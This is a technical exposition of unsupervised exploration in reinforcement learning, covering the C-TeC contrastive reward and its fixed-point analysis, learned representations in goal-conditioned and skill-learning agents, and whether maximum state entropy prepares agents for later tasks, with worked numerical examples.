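Mohamed and colleagues ask whether this game can converge. They assume a perfect critic, let the agent choose its state-action distribution p_π(s, a) directly, and take the future state to be the next state, which is deterministic. They also assume that after each round the buffer's distribution of future states becomes (1 − α) p_T(s_f) + α p_π(s_f), with α between 0 and 1.

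Letting the agent choose p_π(s, a) directly is a strong assumption, because it ignores the requirement that the time spent in a state balance the flow into it. In the corridor with rooms L, M and R, the agent could then spend a third of its time in each room, although it actually has to spend about half in M.

The first step is to find distributions that the agent has no reason to change. The mutual information is a concave function of p_π(s, a), and its derivative with respect to the weight on one state–action pair is, apart from constants, that pair's divergence D_KL(p_T(s_f | s, a) ‖ p_T(s_f)). If two pairs the agent uses had different divergences, it could do better by moving weight to the pair with the smaller divergence. At a fixed point, every pair the agent uses must therefore have the same divergence.

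The same condition holds where the mutual information reaches its maximum, the channel capacity used to define empowerment. The mutual information is concave here, so any interior stationary point is a maximum. This agent acts to reduce the mutual information, so that point is an unstable equilibrium.

The buffer's distribution over future states also has to stop changing. When new experience arrives, each pair's divergence changes by the average, over its futures, of log [p_T(s_f) / p_new(s_f)], where p_T and p_new are the buffer's distributions before and after the update. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which does not affect the argument.) For the divergences to remain equal across all pairs, the ratio must be the same for every future state. Both distributions sum to one, so the ratio must be one, which requires the agent's current distribution over future states,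 p_π(s_f), to equal p_T(s_f).

The last step is to disturb such a point slightly and see whether the disturbance dies out. To first order, the deviations of policy and buffer in the next round are

δp_π′ = (1 − ηH) δp_π

δp_T′ = α(1 − ηH) δp_π + (1 − α) δp_T

Here η is the size of the policy's learning step, 1 is the identity matrix, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the mutual information. The Jacobian, the matrix of these coefficients, has the eigenvalues of 1 − ηH together with 1 − α. Because the mutual information is concave, H has no positive eigenvalues, so 1 − ηH has none below one. Any direction in which the mutual information curves downward has an eigenvalue above one, so deviations in that direction grow. In a direction in which it is flat, a deviation neither grows nor shrinks. Mohamed and colleagues call such points semi-stable.

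When there are two equally likely next states, the mutual information equals the entropy of the next state, and its second derivative along the line between the two states gives H an eigenvalue of −2. If η is 0.1, a deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, so one percentage point becomes about six after ten rounds. Under these assumptions, the entropy is curved in every direction that changes the next-state distribution, so the only flat directions are trivial, such as shifting probability between two buttons that open the same door.

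The Jacobian is a simplification because the policy in it responds to the mutual information computed from its own distribution, while the reward depends on the buffer. If the policy responds to the buffer instead, with η and α both at 0.1, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to about 1.11, and the point is still unstable.

Mohamed and colleagues conclude that standard environments have no stable fixed points that are easy to reach, so the distribution over reached states keeps changing.

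### The opposite sign from the minimum-density rule

Looking only one certain step ahead has a consequence that Mohamed and colleagues do not spell out. If an action leads to one certain next state s′, the surprise term is zero and all that remains is

r(s, a) = log p_T(s′)

The ideal C-TeC agent earns the most reward by going to the state that is already most common in its buffer. In the analysis by Pitis and colleagues, an agent that always reaches its goal maximises the exact opposite reward, −log p. The equal-divergence condition then requires log p_T(s′) to be the same for all next states, so the buffer must be uniform over them. MEGA seeks this uniform distribution, but the ideal C-TeC agent moves away from it.

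Suppose an agent can always move to either of two states, A or B, and the buffer holds 60% A and 40% B. The C-TeC reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51 for A and ln 0.4 = −0.92 for B, so the agent goes to A. An agent following the minimum-density rule goes to B instead. In the table, each agent always takes its preferred option, and each round adds new experience with weight α = 0.1.

| Round | Buffer under log p (A, B) | Entropy (nats) | Buffer under −log p (A, B) | Entropy (nats) |
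| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.36 | 0.653 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.630 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.404 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.692 |

If the buffer starts at exactly 50% each, the first agent is indifferent, but a single chance visit to A sends it to A from then on. States it has never visited get a reward of log 0, or minus infinity, whereas the large-buffer version of MEGA's rule gives them plus infinity.

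In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) deliberately used the reward log p(s) to make an agent minimise the entropy of the states it visits, which they described as the opposite of entropy-maximising exploration. Their p covers only the current episode, not a buffer of all past experience. They expected the reward to be useful where the world produces disorder by itself. For example, a robot in changing weather would have to build a shelter to keep its surroundings predictable. Their agents learned to clear rows in Tetris and dodge fireballs in Doom. They also warned that in static environments such an agent may find a trivial solution, such as staying put. A maze where nothing moves unless the agent does is a static environment.

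The C-TeC paper describes the reward in two ways. Beside the formula, Mohamed and colleagues write that it favours visited states that are distant in time and does not give high rewards to unvisited ones. In a later discussion of the two orders of the KL divergence, they write that mode-seeking makes the agent prioritise unfamiliar states. When only one next state is possible, the formula supports only the first description.

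### The collapsed solutions

The stable points for the ideal one-step agent are distributions that put all their weight on one state. The fixed-point analysis excludes these distributions, which Mohamed and colleagues call "uninteresting" and report not seeing in practice. If state A makes up 99% of the buffer and state B the other 1%, the reward is −0.01 for A and −4.61 for B, and each further visit to A widens the gap. An agent that minimises a concave function over all distributions always ends up at a corner, where one state has all the weight.

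They expect no such collapse because the agent acts at random at first, the buffer mixes many policies, and the agent keeps meeting new states. None of these reasons comes from the equations. They offer them mainly to explain why semi-stable points are hard to reach, and add that random early behaviour keeps the agent from doing nothing. In the example, random behaviour delays the collapse but does not reverse it, and a buffer that begins at 51% A still drifts to A.

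The analysis also leaves out the action-entropy bonus in Soft Actor-Critic and PPO, the two algorithms that train C-TeC's policies. If this bonus has weight w, the best policy in the two-state example chooses A with probability proportional to p(A)^(1/w). When the buffer is 60% A, a weight of 2 gives A a probability of 55%, so the buffer drifts back towards an even split. A weight of 1/2 gives 69%, so the buffer still drifts away from it. At a weight of 1, the policy matches the buffer, which stays the same. A strong enough entropy bonus can therefore make the uniform distribution stable, but the stability then comes from the bonus, not the contrastive reward.

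The offset in the critic could also avoid this problem. Mohamed and colleagues point out that their reward omits one term of the contrastive loss, the logarithm of the summed exponentiated scores. They argue that this term is approximately log p̂(s), where p̂(s) estimates how common the current state is, so including it would lead the agent to minimise state entropy. They cite *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024), which identified an "anti-exploration term" in the usual rewards for learning distinguishable skills and found that removing it let agents cover more of the state space.

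If the critic equalled the log ratio exactly, the omitted part would be a constant, because the ratio p_T(s_f | s, a) / p_T(s_f) averages one over random futures. It can follow log p̂(s) only if the critic has an offset of that size. In that case, the reward −C contains an extra −log p̂(s), a novelty bonus for the present state that is missing from the ideal formula. In the one-step case, the reward becomes

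r = log p(s′) − log p(s)

The agent gains log p when it enters a state and loses the same amount one step later. With the policies' discount of 0.99, this shrinks the pull towards familiar states to a hundredth of its strength. Mohamed and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the approximation they use and depends on how well that approximation holds. If it does hold, the idealised theory mispredicts the agent's behaviour because it assumes there is no such offset.

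The fixed-point analysis also cannot show where the distribution goes after it leaves an unstable point, or how much of the environment it covers on the way. The buffer that moves from 60% A to 86% A is "constantly evolving" too, but its entropy falls every round. An agent that alternated forever between two rooms out of a hundred would also have no fixed point. Mohamed and colleagues leave open whether the process reaches some moving steady state and whether that state is broad.

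### Futures many steps ahead

The one-step assumption is close to true only in Craftax, where Mohamed and colleagues set the critic's discount to 0.3, which puts about 91% of the weight on the two shortest gaps. With the 0.99 used for the robots, the average gap is about a hundred steps. An action then has a distribution of futures even in a deterministic environment, so the surprise term is no longer zero. This distribution also changes whenever the policy does, so the fixed-point analysis cannot include it.

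Mohamed and colleagues use a small example to illustrate the long-range reward. From a root, the agent goes left or right and has no further choices as it moves down that branch. On the left, it descends one level per step until it reaches the leaf. On the right, it stays where it is with 90% probability at each step. Episodes last 30 steps and the discount is 0.99.

The C-TeC agent learns to go left. Mohamed and colleagues compare it with an agent trained using ETD (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*), and that agent goes right. ETD also trains a contrastive critic, but with a symmetrised loss that removes the offset, and it converts the critic's scores into a distance that grows with the time needed to get from one state to another. The agent's reward is its distance from the nearest state it has already visited in the episode. One level down is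 a distance of 0.096 on the slow right branch and 0.010 on the fast left branch, so the reward per level is about ten times as large on the right.

The C-TeC agent's choice has two causes. Because the branches share no states below the root, the ideal reward averaged over the steps in one branch is

log(share of the buffer in that branch) − I(present position; future position)

where the mutual information is taken within the branch. In the fast branch the agent is at the leaf for 28 of its 30 steps, so its present position reveals almost nothing new about its future, and the mutual information is about 0.01 nats. In the slow branch it is about 0.37, if futures are equally likely to be any remaining step of the episode. With the buffer split evenly between the branches, the average reward per step is −0.70 on the left and −1.07 on the right.

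The first term again rewards whatever is already common. If more than about 59% of the buffer came from the slow branch, going right would give a higher reward, and more visits would increase its lead. So even with a perfect critic, the outcome can depend on which branch the agent happened to try more often early in training.

An agent that maximises state entropy would mix the two branches, going left in about 31% of its runs, because the slow branch spreads the agent's time over three positions while the fast branch leaves it at one leaf.

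The surprise term has more influence on behaviour in a second example, where the agent moves through a tree and can go left, go right or stay. At the first level below the root, attempts to go further down fail 90% of the time. After 20,000 episodes of ten steps each, the ETD agent goes down to the deepest node and tries to stay there. The C-TeC agent waits at the first level, from which several different futures are still possible. Mohamed and colleagues regard this as an advantage when progress involves long waits, since an agent that looks back can keep returning to places that are merely slow to reach. But the C-TeC agent is rewarded for having many possible futures, whether or not it visits them.

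## What changes when the representation is learned?

With a perfect critic, a C-TeC agent that looks one step ahead in a deterministic environment gets the most reward by returning to the states it has visited most. In practice, C-TeC agents with a learned critic spread through large mazes. Looking many steps ahead may explain part of the difference, but Mohamed and colleagues argue that the learned representation also contributes to exploration.

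Their critic consists of two networks. One turns the current state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a future state into a vector ψ(s_f). Each vector has 64 numbers and a length of one. For a sampled future, the agent earns the distance between the two vectors:

r(s, a) = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

Training pulls the vectors of true pairs together. Where the networks lack the features needed to recognise a true future, the vectors stay apart and the agent receives more reward. The reward therefore includes representation error, which the ideal formula leaves out.

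### How far the agents explored

Mohamed and colleagues tested C-TeC on a simulated ant in a maze, a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, and a robot arm that can move a cube between bins. They counted the distinct positions that the ant's body, the humanoid's body or the cube reached. Across five seeds, C-TeC reached more positions than random actions, random network distillation, APT, and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards prediction error on features the agent can control. This held whether the critic's future state was the full state or only the position being counted.

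The table gives the average number of positions and the standard deviation. The last column is for a 2015 method that learns a model of the environment.

| Environment | C-TeC, 30M steps | C-TeC, 50M steps | C-TeC, 500M steps | Model-based method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 1,119 ± 304 | 1,916 ± 430 | 2,500 ± 300 | 849 ± 63 |
| Humanoid | 102 ± 11 | 143 ± 34 | 230 ± 40 | 31 ± 8 |
| Arm (cube) | 31,150 ± 3,156 | 40,000 ± 14,000 | 135,000 ± 10,000 | 35,000 ± 3,170 |

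The humanoid learned to leave its maze by jumping over the wall, which no agent trained with the other methods did.

C-TeC and ETD did about equally well on the ant maze. C-TeC did better with the humanoid, though its results varied more, and ETD did better with the arm. C-TeC was clearly ahead in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The comparison gave C-TeC some advantage, because Mohamed and colleagues tried several configurations of their own method and kept the best, but ran ETD with its published settings.

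In Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, the agents trained for a billion steps without a task reward. C-TeC unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making tools, than random network distillation, ICM or E3B.

Mohamed and colleagues also placed a noisy region in a 256 × 256 grid, and their agent still visited every cell. They credit the contrastive representation, because noise redrawn at every step does not help the critic recognise a true future. But a perfect critic would ignore such noise too. If an action leads to a room whose screen shows one of eight random images, the noise raises the surprise term by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and lowers the familiarity term by the same amount. The ideal account therefore explains the result as well as the learned one does. The test also included no other method, so it does not show how difficult the grid was.

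### A more flexible critic explores worse

Mohamed and colleagues found better evidence that the representation matters when they replaced the two networks with a single one that takes the state, action and future together. The single network explored poorly, even though a large enough one can in principle express every critic that the pair can, and many others, because it can compute both vectors and their distance internally. If C-TeC explored well because its critic came close to the true log ratio, the single network should have done at least as well.

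The ideal analysis would predict this if the single network learned the ratio more accurately, since an accurate critic draws a one-step agent to familiar places. The single network may instead add a different offset to the scores of each state and action, which would change the reward. Mohamed and colleagues do not report how close either critic came to the true ratio, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

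The distance form may also provide a novelty bonus. Two unrelated unit vectors in 64 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, which makes the Euclidean distance between them about 1.41. If training has brought a familiar pair to within 30 degrees of each other, their distance is 0.52, so a pair that the critic has not learned to match gets nearly three times the bonus. The output of a single network has no comparable default for unfamiliar inputs. Removing the unit-length restriction also made exploration much worse, which fits this explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

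Another ablation makes the offset that could turn C-TeC's reward into a bonus for rare states look less important. Mohamed and colleagues removed the offset by training the critic with a symmetric loss like ETD's, and exploration was about the same as with the ordinary loss in all environments. Any novelty bonus must then come at least partly from the limits of the distance form.

Mohamed and colleagues also reversed the KL divergence in the reward, to −D_KL(p_T(s_f) ‖ p_T(s_f | s, a)). Both versions reach their maximum of zero when an action's futures match the buffer, but the agent trained on the reversed reward explored poorly. They conclude that the mode-seeking order is essential. A simpler reason may be that the reversed reward, when written with the critic, is the average score over random states from the buffer, so it is higher the closer the agent is, on average, to the states it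 has seen. If the buffer covered five rooms in a row equally, and the learned distance between two rooms equalled the number of moves between them, the reward would be −1.2 in the middle room and −2 at either end, so the agent would stay in the middle.

Some design choices mattered less. Several ways of sampling future states beat the other methods, and most contrastive losses worked about equally well. The best distance measure was the sum of absolute differences for the robots and straight-line distance for Craftax.

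### Exploring with one goal and no reward

C-TeC adds an exploration reward to its learned critic, but the agent in single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning explores without one. It always tries to reach the same distant goal g, choosing actions with a high score φ(s, a)·ψ(g), the inner product of two unit vectors. It also receives a bonus for action entropy. The ideal critic cannot explain this exploration. Before the agent first reaches the goal, the buffer does not contain it, so both probabilities in the goal's log ratio are zero and the ratio is undefined.

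Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, trace the exploration to the representation. They assume that training aligns φ(s, a) with the average vector of the states that follow. The score for the goal is then, up to a positive factor,

(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g)]

This is an ordinary discounted return in which the reward at each state is its similarity to the goal. The agent therefore seeks states that its critic represents as similar to the goal, whether or not they are near it.

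The assumption is strong because a unit vector can equal an average of unit vectors only if they are all identical, so the exact version requires all the futures of an action to share one vector. Bastankhah and colleagues also prove a weaker version, in which the action's vector is only proportional to the average, by assuming that the critic equals the true log ratio. But the critic is an inner product of two unit vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, so it can equal the log ratio only if no future is more than about 2.7 times as likely after an action as it is overall.

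Before the agent finds the goal, training lowers the implicit reward wherever the agent goes. At the start, the vectors of all states are nearly the same and so resemble the goal's vector. The contrastive loss trains the vectors to distinguish states. A component that all the vectors share does not help with this, so each update leaves it unchanged and lengthens the vector in other directions. Rescaling the vector to length one then shrinks the shared component. If each update lengthened the vectors by 1%, a similarity of 0.9 to the goal's vector would fall to 0.33 after 100 updates and to about 0.05 after 300. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the similarity falls to zero when all vectors start with the same shared component, the batch is large and the goal's vector stays fixed.

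So the agent leaves places it has searched and moves to ones that still look promising. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this to R-MAX, an algorithm for small environments that is as optimistic about unknown states as the planner of Hazan and colleagues.

Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a true future state for the states along the way, and training pulls their vectors towards the goal's vector. This leaves a trail of high similarity from the start to the goal. The trail appeared consistently in the experiments, but there is no proof that it must form.

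### Testing the representation without neural networks

To find out whether neural networks cause this behaviour, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version without them. A lookup table stores a vector of 16 numbers for each state, and the agent knows the true transitions, so it only has to learn the vectors. They tested it on a four-room maze and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the puzzle, frequently visited states became less similar to the goal before the first successes and more similar afterwards, as the theory predicts.

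They then changed the representation or the way the agent collected data. The last two tests in the table used neural networks.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A separate score for every pair of states instead of vectors | About 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and a low success rate |
| A random vector as the goal, matching no real state | The agent covered the whole maze, then wandered at random |
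| A new random goal vector in every episode | Similarity did not fall to zero, and the agent often got stuck |
| The goal's vector assigned to a patch of the maze | The agent often detoured to the patch even after finding the real goal |
| The negative of the goal's vector assigned to one room | The agent avoided the room and took other routes |

The first change supports the same conclusion as C-TeC's single network. With three disks the puzzle has 27 positions, so the vectors hold 432 numbers and the table of pairs holds 729. The table can store any set of scores, yet the agent explores far worse with it, probably because a score for the goal changes only when the goal appears in the data. Until then every state keeps its initial score, and the agent has no reason to leave a room it has searched. With vectors, learning to tell two non-goal states apart also changes how similar both are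 to the goal.

Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that the exploration comes from low-rank representations, meaning that each state is described by fewer numbers than there are states. Their experiments show clearly that the exploration does not require neural networks. The evidence about rank is weaker, because replacing the vectors with a table also removes the shared starting component and the rescaling to length one. Their proof relies on those two features and assumes that the vectors have many dimensions. Varying the number of dimensions while keeping everything else fixed would be a more direct test.

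The dependence on starting vectors also leaves some areas unexplored. In one version of the maze, two small patches started with vectors perpendicular to the goal's. The single-goal agent explored the rest of the maze but avoided these patches, although it had no evidence about what they contained. An agent that chose a random goal vector in each episode visited the patches.

Bastankhah and colleagues also compared the neural version with an agent that received a reward for reaching the goal and a novelty bonus from random network distillation. They added a third coordinate to the four-room maze. In one test this coordinate was random noise in one room, and in the other the agent could control it but did not need it to reach the goal. The table shows the share of all cells that each agent visited in 300,000 steps, with at least five seeds.

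| Maze | Cells | Single-goal agent | Novelty bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 121 | 90% | 82% |
| Noise in one room | 371 | 36% | 91% |
| Controllable but unneeded coordinate | 1,331 | 40% | 65% |

Bastankhah and colleagues count low coverage in the last two rows as a success because the extra cells do not help the agent reach its goal. In the noisy maze, those cells would not help with any task. But an agent without a goal cannot know whether a later task will need the controllable coordinate.

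### The form of the critic in skill learning

Skill-learning methods also depend on the form of the critic. The agent draws a random vector z, called a skill, and follows a policy that depends on z. The usual aim, as in DIAYN, is high mutual information between skills and behaviour, which makes the skills easy to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues built a method of this kind, contrastive successor features, whose critic scores a move from s to s′ as

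(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is (φ(s_end) − φ(s_start))·z, so to score well the agent has to end up far from its starting point in the learned space, in the direction of z. If each step changes φ by one unit, an agent that takes ten steps in the direction of z scores 10, while one that steps back and forth scores 0.

Mutual information alone does not require this, because it stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the states. Skills that differ only in which leg the agent twitches can be as recognisable as skills that take it to different places. When Zheng and colleagues let one network process both states together, the cancellation no longer occurred and the simulated ant lost its coverage. Gaussian and Laplacian critics, which use distances, also failed, and they call the effect of all three alternatives "catastrophic". As printed,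 the formulas for the two distance-based critics omit the skill, which would make them useless for recognising it, so the tested versions may differ. Distances worked best in C-TeC, so the right form depends on the reward the critic has to supply.

The reward also leaves out the anti-exploration term of the contrastive loss, which subtracts the logarithm of the average of exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′) over random skills z′. With two-dimensional skills, a step of length 1 in the direction of z earns 1 without the term and 0.76 with it, while a step of length 4 earns 4 without it and 1.58 with it. Once the skill is easy to recognise, the full reward increases slowly with step length, which may be why agents cover more ground without the term.

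### Conditions for recovering the true state

Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which contrastive successor features recover the true state. The result is that φ = As, where s is the true state and A is a fixed matrix. The learned vectors may rotate or stretch the state but cannot bend it. The proof requires that:

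- The skills have length one and point in enough directions. If the state has d numbers, at least d + 1 skills are necessary.
- Under each skill, changes of state cluster symmetrically around the direction of the skill.
- Over all skills together, changes of state are spread evenly over all directions.
- Each change of state identifies one skill.
- The critic uses the inner product above, and training finds its global optimum.
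- Different states always produce different observations, and the observation changes continuously with the state.

The theorem also assumes that the state changes by the same distance at every time step, which would not hold for a walking robot. Reizinger and colleagues support the conditions on changes of state with measurements by Zheng and colleagues, but those measurements are of changes in learned vectors, so they support the conditions only if the learned vectors already correspond to the true state.

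The conditions also assume much of the exploration that the method is meant to produce, since the theorem applies only if skills move the agent in different directions. Reizinger and colleagues prove that maximum action entropy would violate the conditions, because if a policy chooses all actions equally often under every skill, its actions cannot be used to infer which skill it is following. This does not rule out high entropy over states, and the third condition requires the changes of state to have maximum entropy over directions.

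In simulated robots, Reizinger and colleagues fitted a linear map from the learned vectors to the true state, using three to five runs. The fit was good when the agent observed the state directly. With camera images, it was still good for states but only moderate for changes in state. The test is easier with direct observations because the encoder could copy its input, and the researchers added connections that help it do so. With too few skills, the ant covered less ground and the fit was worse.

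### Entropy measured in a learned space

A linear relation between φ and the true state would also make it safer to maximise entropy in a learned space. For a smooth, one-to-one encoder φ of a continuous state,

H(φ(S)) = H(S) + E[log |det J(S)|]

where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ, and its determinant says how much φ stretches the space around a state. If φ is linear, the last term is the same everywhere, so maximising either entropy gives the same behaviour. Otherwise, the agent can raise the entropy of φ by spending time where the encoder stretches the space most.

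MEGA's density estimate has the same problem, as the example of the corridor of length 1 showed. If the agent can divide its time there as it likes, the division that spreads the encoder's output most evenly depends on how the encoder represents the agent's position x.

| Encoder output | Share of time in the far half |
| --- | --- |
| x | 50% |
| x² | 75% |
| √x | 29% |

All three encoders keep exactly the same information about the agent's position.

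APT estimates entropy from the distances between nearest neighbours in the learned space. With little data, even a linear encoder can change the agent's choice. Suppose an agent has stood at 0, 1 and 2 metres along a corridor with a lamp switched off. It can now walk to 4 metres, or stay at 2 metres and turn the lamp's brightness up to 1. Without the encoder, the agent would walk, because that takes it 2 units from its nearest earlier state, while turning up the lamp takes it only 1. If the encoder multiplies brightness by 3, turning up the lamp takes the agent 3 units away, so it would do that instead.

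| Encoder output | Nearest neighbour after walking | Nearest neighbour after using the lamp | Agent chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| position, brightness | 2 | 1 | walking |
| position, 5 × brightness | 2 | 5 | the lamp |
| position only | 2 | 0 | walking |

The exact entropies of the first two outputs always differ by ln 5, so maximising either one exactly would favour the same policies. With enough data in every region, maximising the nearest-neighbour estimate would too. But the humanoid's observation has 268 numbers, and no buffer can fill such a space densely.

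C-TeC may have beaten APT partly because its encoder emphasised the body's position, and the score counted only positions. In these experiments, APT trained its encoder to match noisy copies of the same observation and to separate different observations. The angle of a knee helps with this as much as the position of the body does. C-TeC's encoder has to match a state with one that may come a hundred steps later, and the body's position is probably much more useful for this than a knee angle.

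A learned space can also make an agent maximise the entropy of the wrong quantity. Zheng and colleagues show that their anti-exploration term is approximately an estimate of the entropy of φ(s′) − φ(s), the change in representation at each step. An agent can maximise this entropy by stepping in a random direction each time, but it then stays close to where it started, whereas an agent that walks steadily in one direction covers a long line with no entropy in its changes.

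## Does broad coverage prepare an agent for later tasks?

An agent that has covered its environment evenly has been near every place where a later task might put a reward. This helps most directly when the agent keeps its pre-training data for later tasks, as in Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent usually keeps a policy instead and adjusts it during a short period with the new reward. The value of a maximum-entropy policy as a starting point then depends on how difficult the adjustment is and which tasks can come up.

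### The worst-case argument

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2022), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of a starting point as a game against an opponent who picks the reward. Lee and colleagues use their result to justify maximising state entropy. The agent starts with the occupancy d_pre, adapts to some other occupancy d*, and pays

cost = (best possible return − return under d*) + D_KL(d* ‖ d_pre)

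The bracketed term is the regret, the return that the adapted agent still misses. The divergence penalises moving away from the starting point. The agent chooses d* to minimise the total, and the opponent chooses the reward to maximise it.

The agent can always move to the best occupancy for the reward. It then has no regret, and its only penalty is the divergence from d_pre. The opponent can force this move by making the rewards so large that any remaining regret would outweigh that penalty. The worst-case penalty is therefore the largest divergence between any achievable occupancy and d_pre, and the best choice of d_pre minimises this maximum.

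If the agent can stay in any state, a task may require it to spend all its time in one state s, which incurs a penalty of −log d_pre(s). The opponent rewards the state the agent visited least in pretraining, so the best pretraining distribution is uniform. With three rooms, a uniform distribution gives a penalty of 1.10 nats whichever room the opponent picks. If the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.22 nats when the task is in the first room and 2.30 nats when it is in either of the others.

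A uniform start can fail to be the best one when the agent cannot reach every distribution, although Lee and colleagues state the result as if it held in general. Suppose the agent presses one of four buttons in each run, and the buttons lead to rooms A, B and C with the probabilities below. Pressing the first three in the right proportions produces a uniform start. The best start comes from pressing them 34%, 37% and 29% of the time, which gives rooms A, B and C shares of 37%, 37% and 26%.

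| Button | A | B | C | Cost from a uniform start (nats) | Cost from the best start (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The best starting policy spends less time in C because no button is certain to lead there, so no task can require the agent to be there all the time.

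### What skill learning cannot provide

The best start in this example is also the average behaviour of an agent that learns skills by maximising the mutual information between skill and room. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that, in general, the average over the learned skills is an optimal initialisation under their cost. They also prove that the learned skills do not include an optimal policy for every reward.

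In the example, the agent achieves the highest mutual information with buttons 1, 2 and 3. Adding button 4 would lower it because its outcomes are too easy to confuse with those of the others. Suppose a later task gives a reward of 1 for reaching C and −10 for reaching A. Button 4 then has an expected reward of 0.7, button 2 has zero, and the other two have negative expected rewards. An agent that only chooses among its skills, buttons 1, 2 and 3, therefore misses the best policy.

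This becomes more likely in larger environments. An optimal set never needs more skills than there are states, but an environment with ten states and four actions has over a million deterministic policies, many of which can be the best for some reward.

The guarantee for the starting point also assumes that a KL divergence measures how hard it is to adapt, which is not true of a neural network learning from a limited number of interactions. Turning a walking policy into a running one may be easy even though the two visit quite different states, while adding one rare but precise movement may be hard.

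### When almost no state matters

An agent that prepares for every possible reward also prepares for rewards that nobody would ever set. Suppose a later task requires eight cubes to lie on particular spots on a square table 40 cm wide, each within 4 cm of its target in both directions. Each cube then has 25 distinguishable positions, and the eight together have 25⁸, or about 153 billion, arrangements (ignoring collisions). An agent that spread a billion steps evenly over these arrangements would see fewer than 1% of them. If people only ever wanted 1,000 of the arrangements, about seven of the agent's billion steps would reach one of them.

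Under the worst-case argument, the uniform start is still the best choice here, with a penalty of log 25⁸, or 25.8 nats, for every task. A start spread evenly over the 1,000 useful arrangements would reduce the penalty to 6.9 nats for tasks that involve those arrangements, but make it infinite for the rest. Uniform coverage is thus the best preparation when designers know nothing about an agent's tasks, though they usually know something about them.

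An agent also has difficulty measuring its own coverage when the state has many dimensions. Ashlag and colleagues point out that the error in the usual nearest-neighbour estimate of state entropy shrinks as n^(−1/D), where n is the number of recorded runs and D the number of dimensions. The error in an average return shrinks as n^(−1/2) whatever the value of D. Halving the error takes four times as much data for the return, but 65,536 times as much for the entropy of eight cubes' horizontal positions, where D is 16.

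Practical methods avoid both problems by measuring entropy over a few chosen features, as Hu and colleagues do for their four-legged robot. Choosing these features adds a human judgement about what later tasks will involve to the entropy objective.

### Pre-training and adaptation on simulated robots

Many researchers test pre-training on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which Laskin, Yarats and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each has four tasks, which for the walker are standing, walking, running and flipping. The agent first acts for 2 million steps without a task reward, and then has 100,000 steps to learn one of the tasks. The benchmark groups methods by whether they reward prediction error or uncertainty, maximise state entropy, or learn distinguishable skills.

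Lee and colleagues used this benchmark to test SEMDICE, which aims for a single policy with maximal state entropy rather than a varied buffer. The algorithm searches for the occupancy d that maximises

H(d) − α · (divergence of d from the buffer)

among the occupancies that some policy can produce. The penalty keeps the solution close to recorded experience. Solving the problem gives each recorded state–action pair a weight, which is how many times more often the best policy would produce it than the buffer contains it. The agent then trains its policy to prefer actions with high weights. For the buffer with 70% A, 25% B and 5% C, an agent that could reach all three equally would get weights of 0.48, 1.33 and 6.67 if there were no penalty.

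The SEMDICE paper first compared its method with simpler rewards in 100 random environments, each with 20 states and four actions. An agent rewarded with −log of a state's share of the buffer brought the buffer's entropy close to the maximum, but its policy never reached maximum entropy, whereas SEMDICE's did. A method that used only fresh data could also reach it, but needed about 100 times as many samples. On MountainCar, the policies of three earlier entropy methods, APT, ProtoRL and MEPOL, kept changing from one snapshot to the next, while SEMDICE settled on one policy with broad coverage.

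On URLB, with ten seeds per task, SEMDICE adapted better than both the earlier entropy methods and the methods that reward prediction error or uncertainty. It did worse than CIC, a skill-learning method that also trains a contrastive representation. Lee and colleagues expect that adding representation learning to SEMDICE would improve its results, but they have not tested this.

The benchmark results support entropy as a pre-training objective, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from coverage. Random network distillation, ensemble disagreement and ProtoRL reached about the same state entropy as SEMDICE on the walker by the end of pre-training. If SEMDICE still adapted better there, something other than its final entropy must have helped.

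### Why a maximum-entropy policy can be hard to represent

For a known reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy with maximal state entropy is usually more complicated. Take an environment with S states and A actions, which has M = A^S deterministic policies. Their theorem says that the maximum-entropy policy is random and visits all states equally often with a probability of at least

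1 − M^S · v^M

where v is a number below 1 that depends only on S. Since v^M shrinks much faster than M^S grows, this probability approaches 1 as actions are added.

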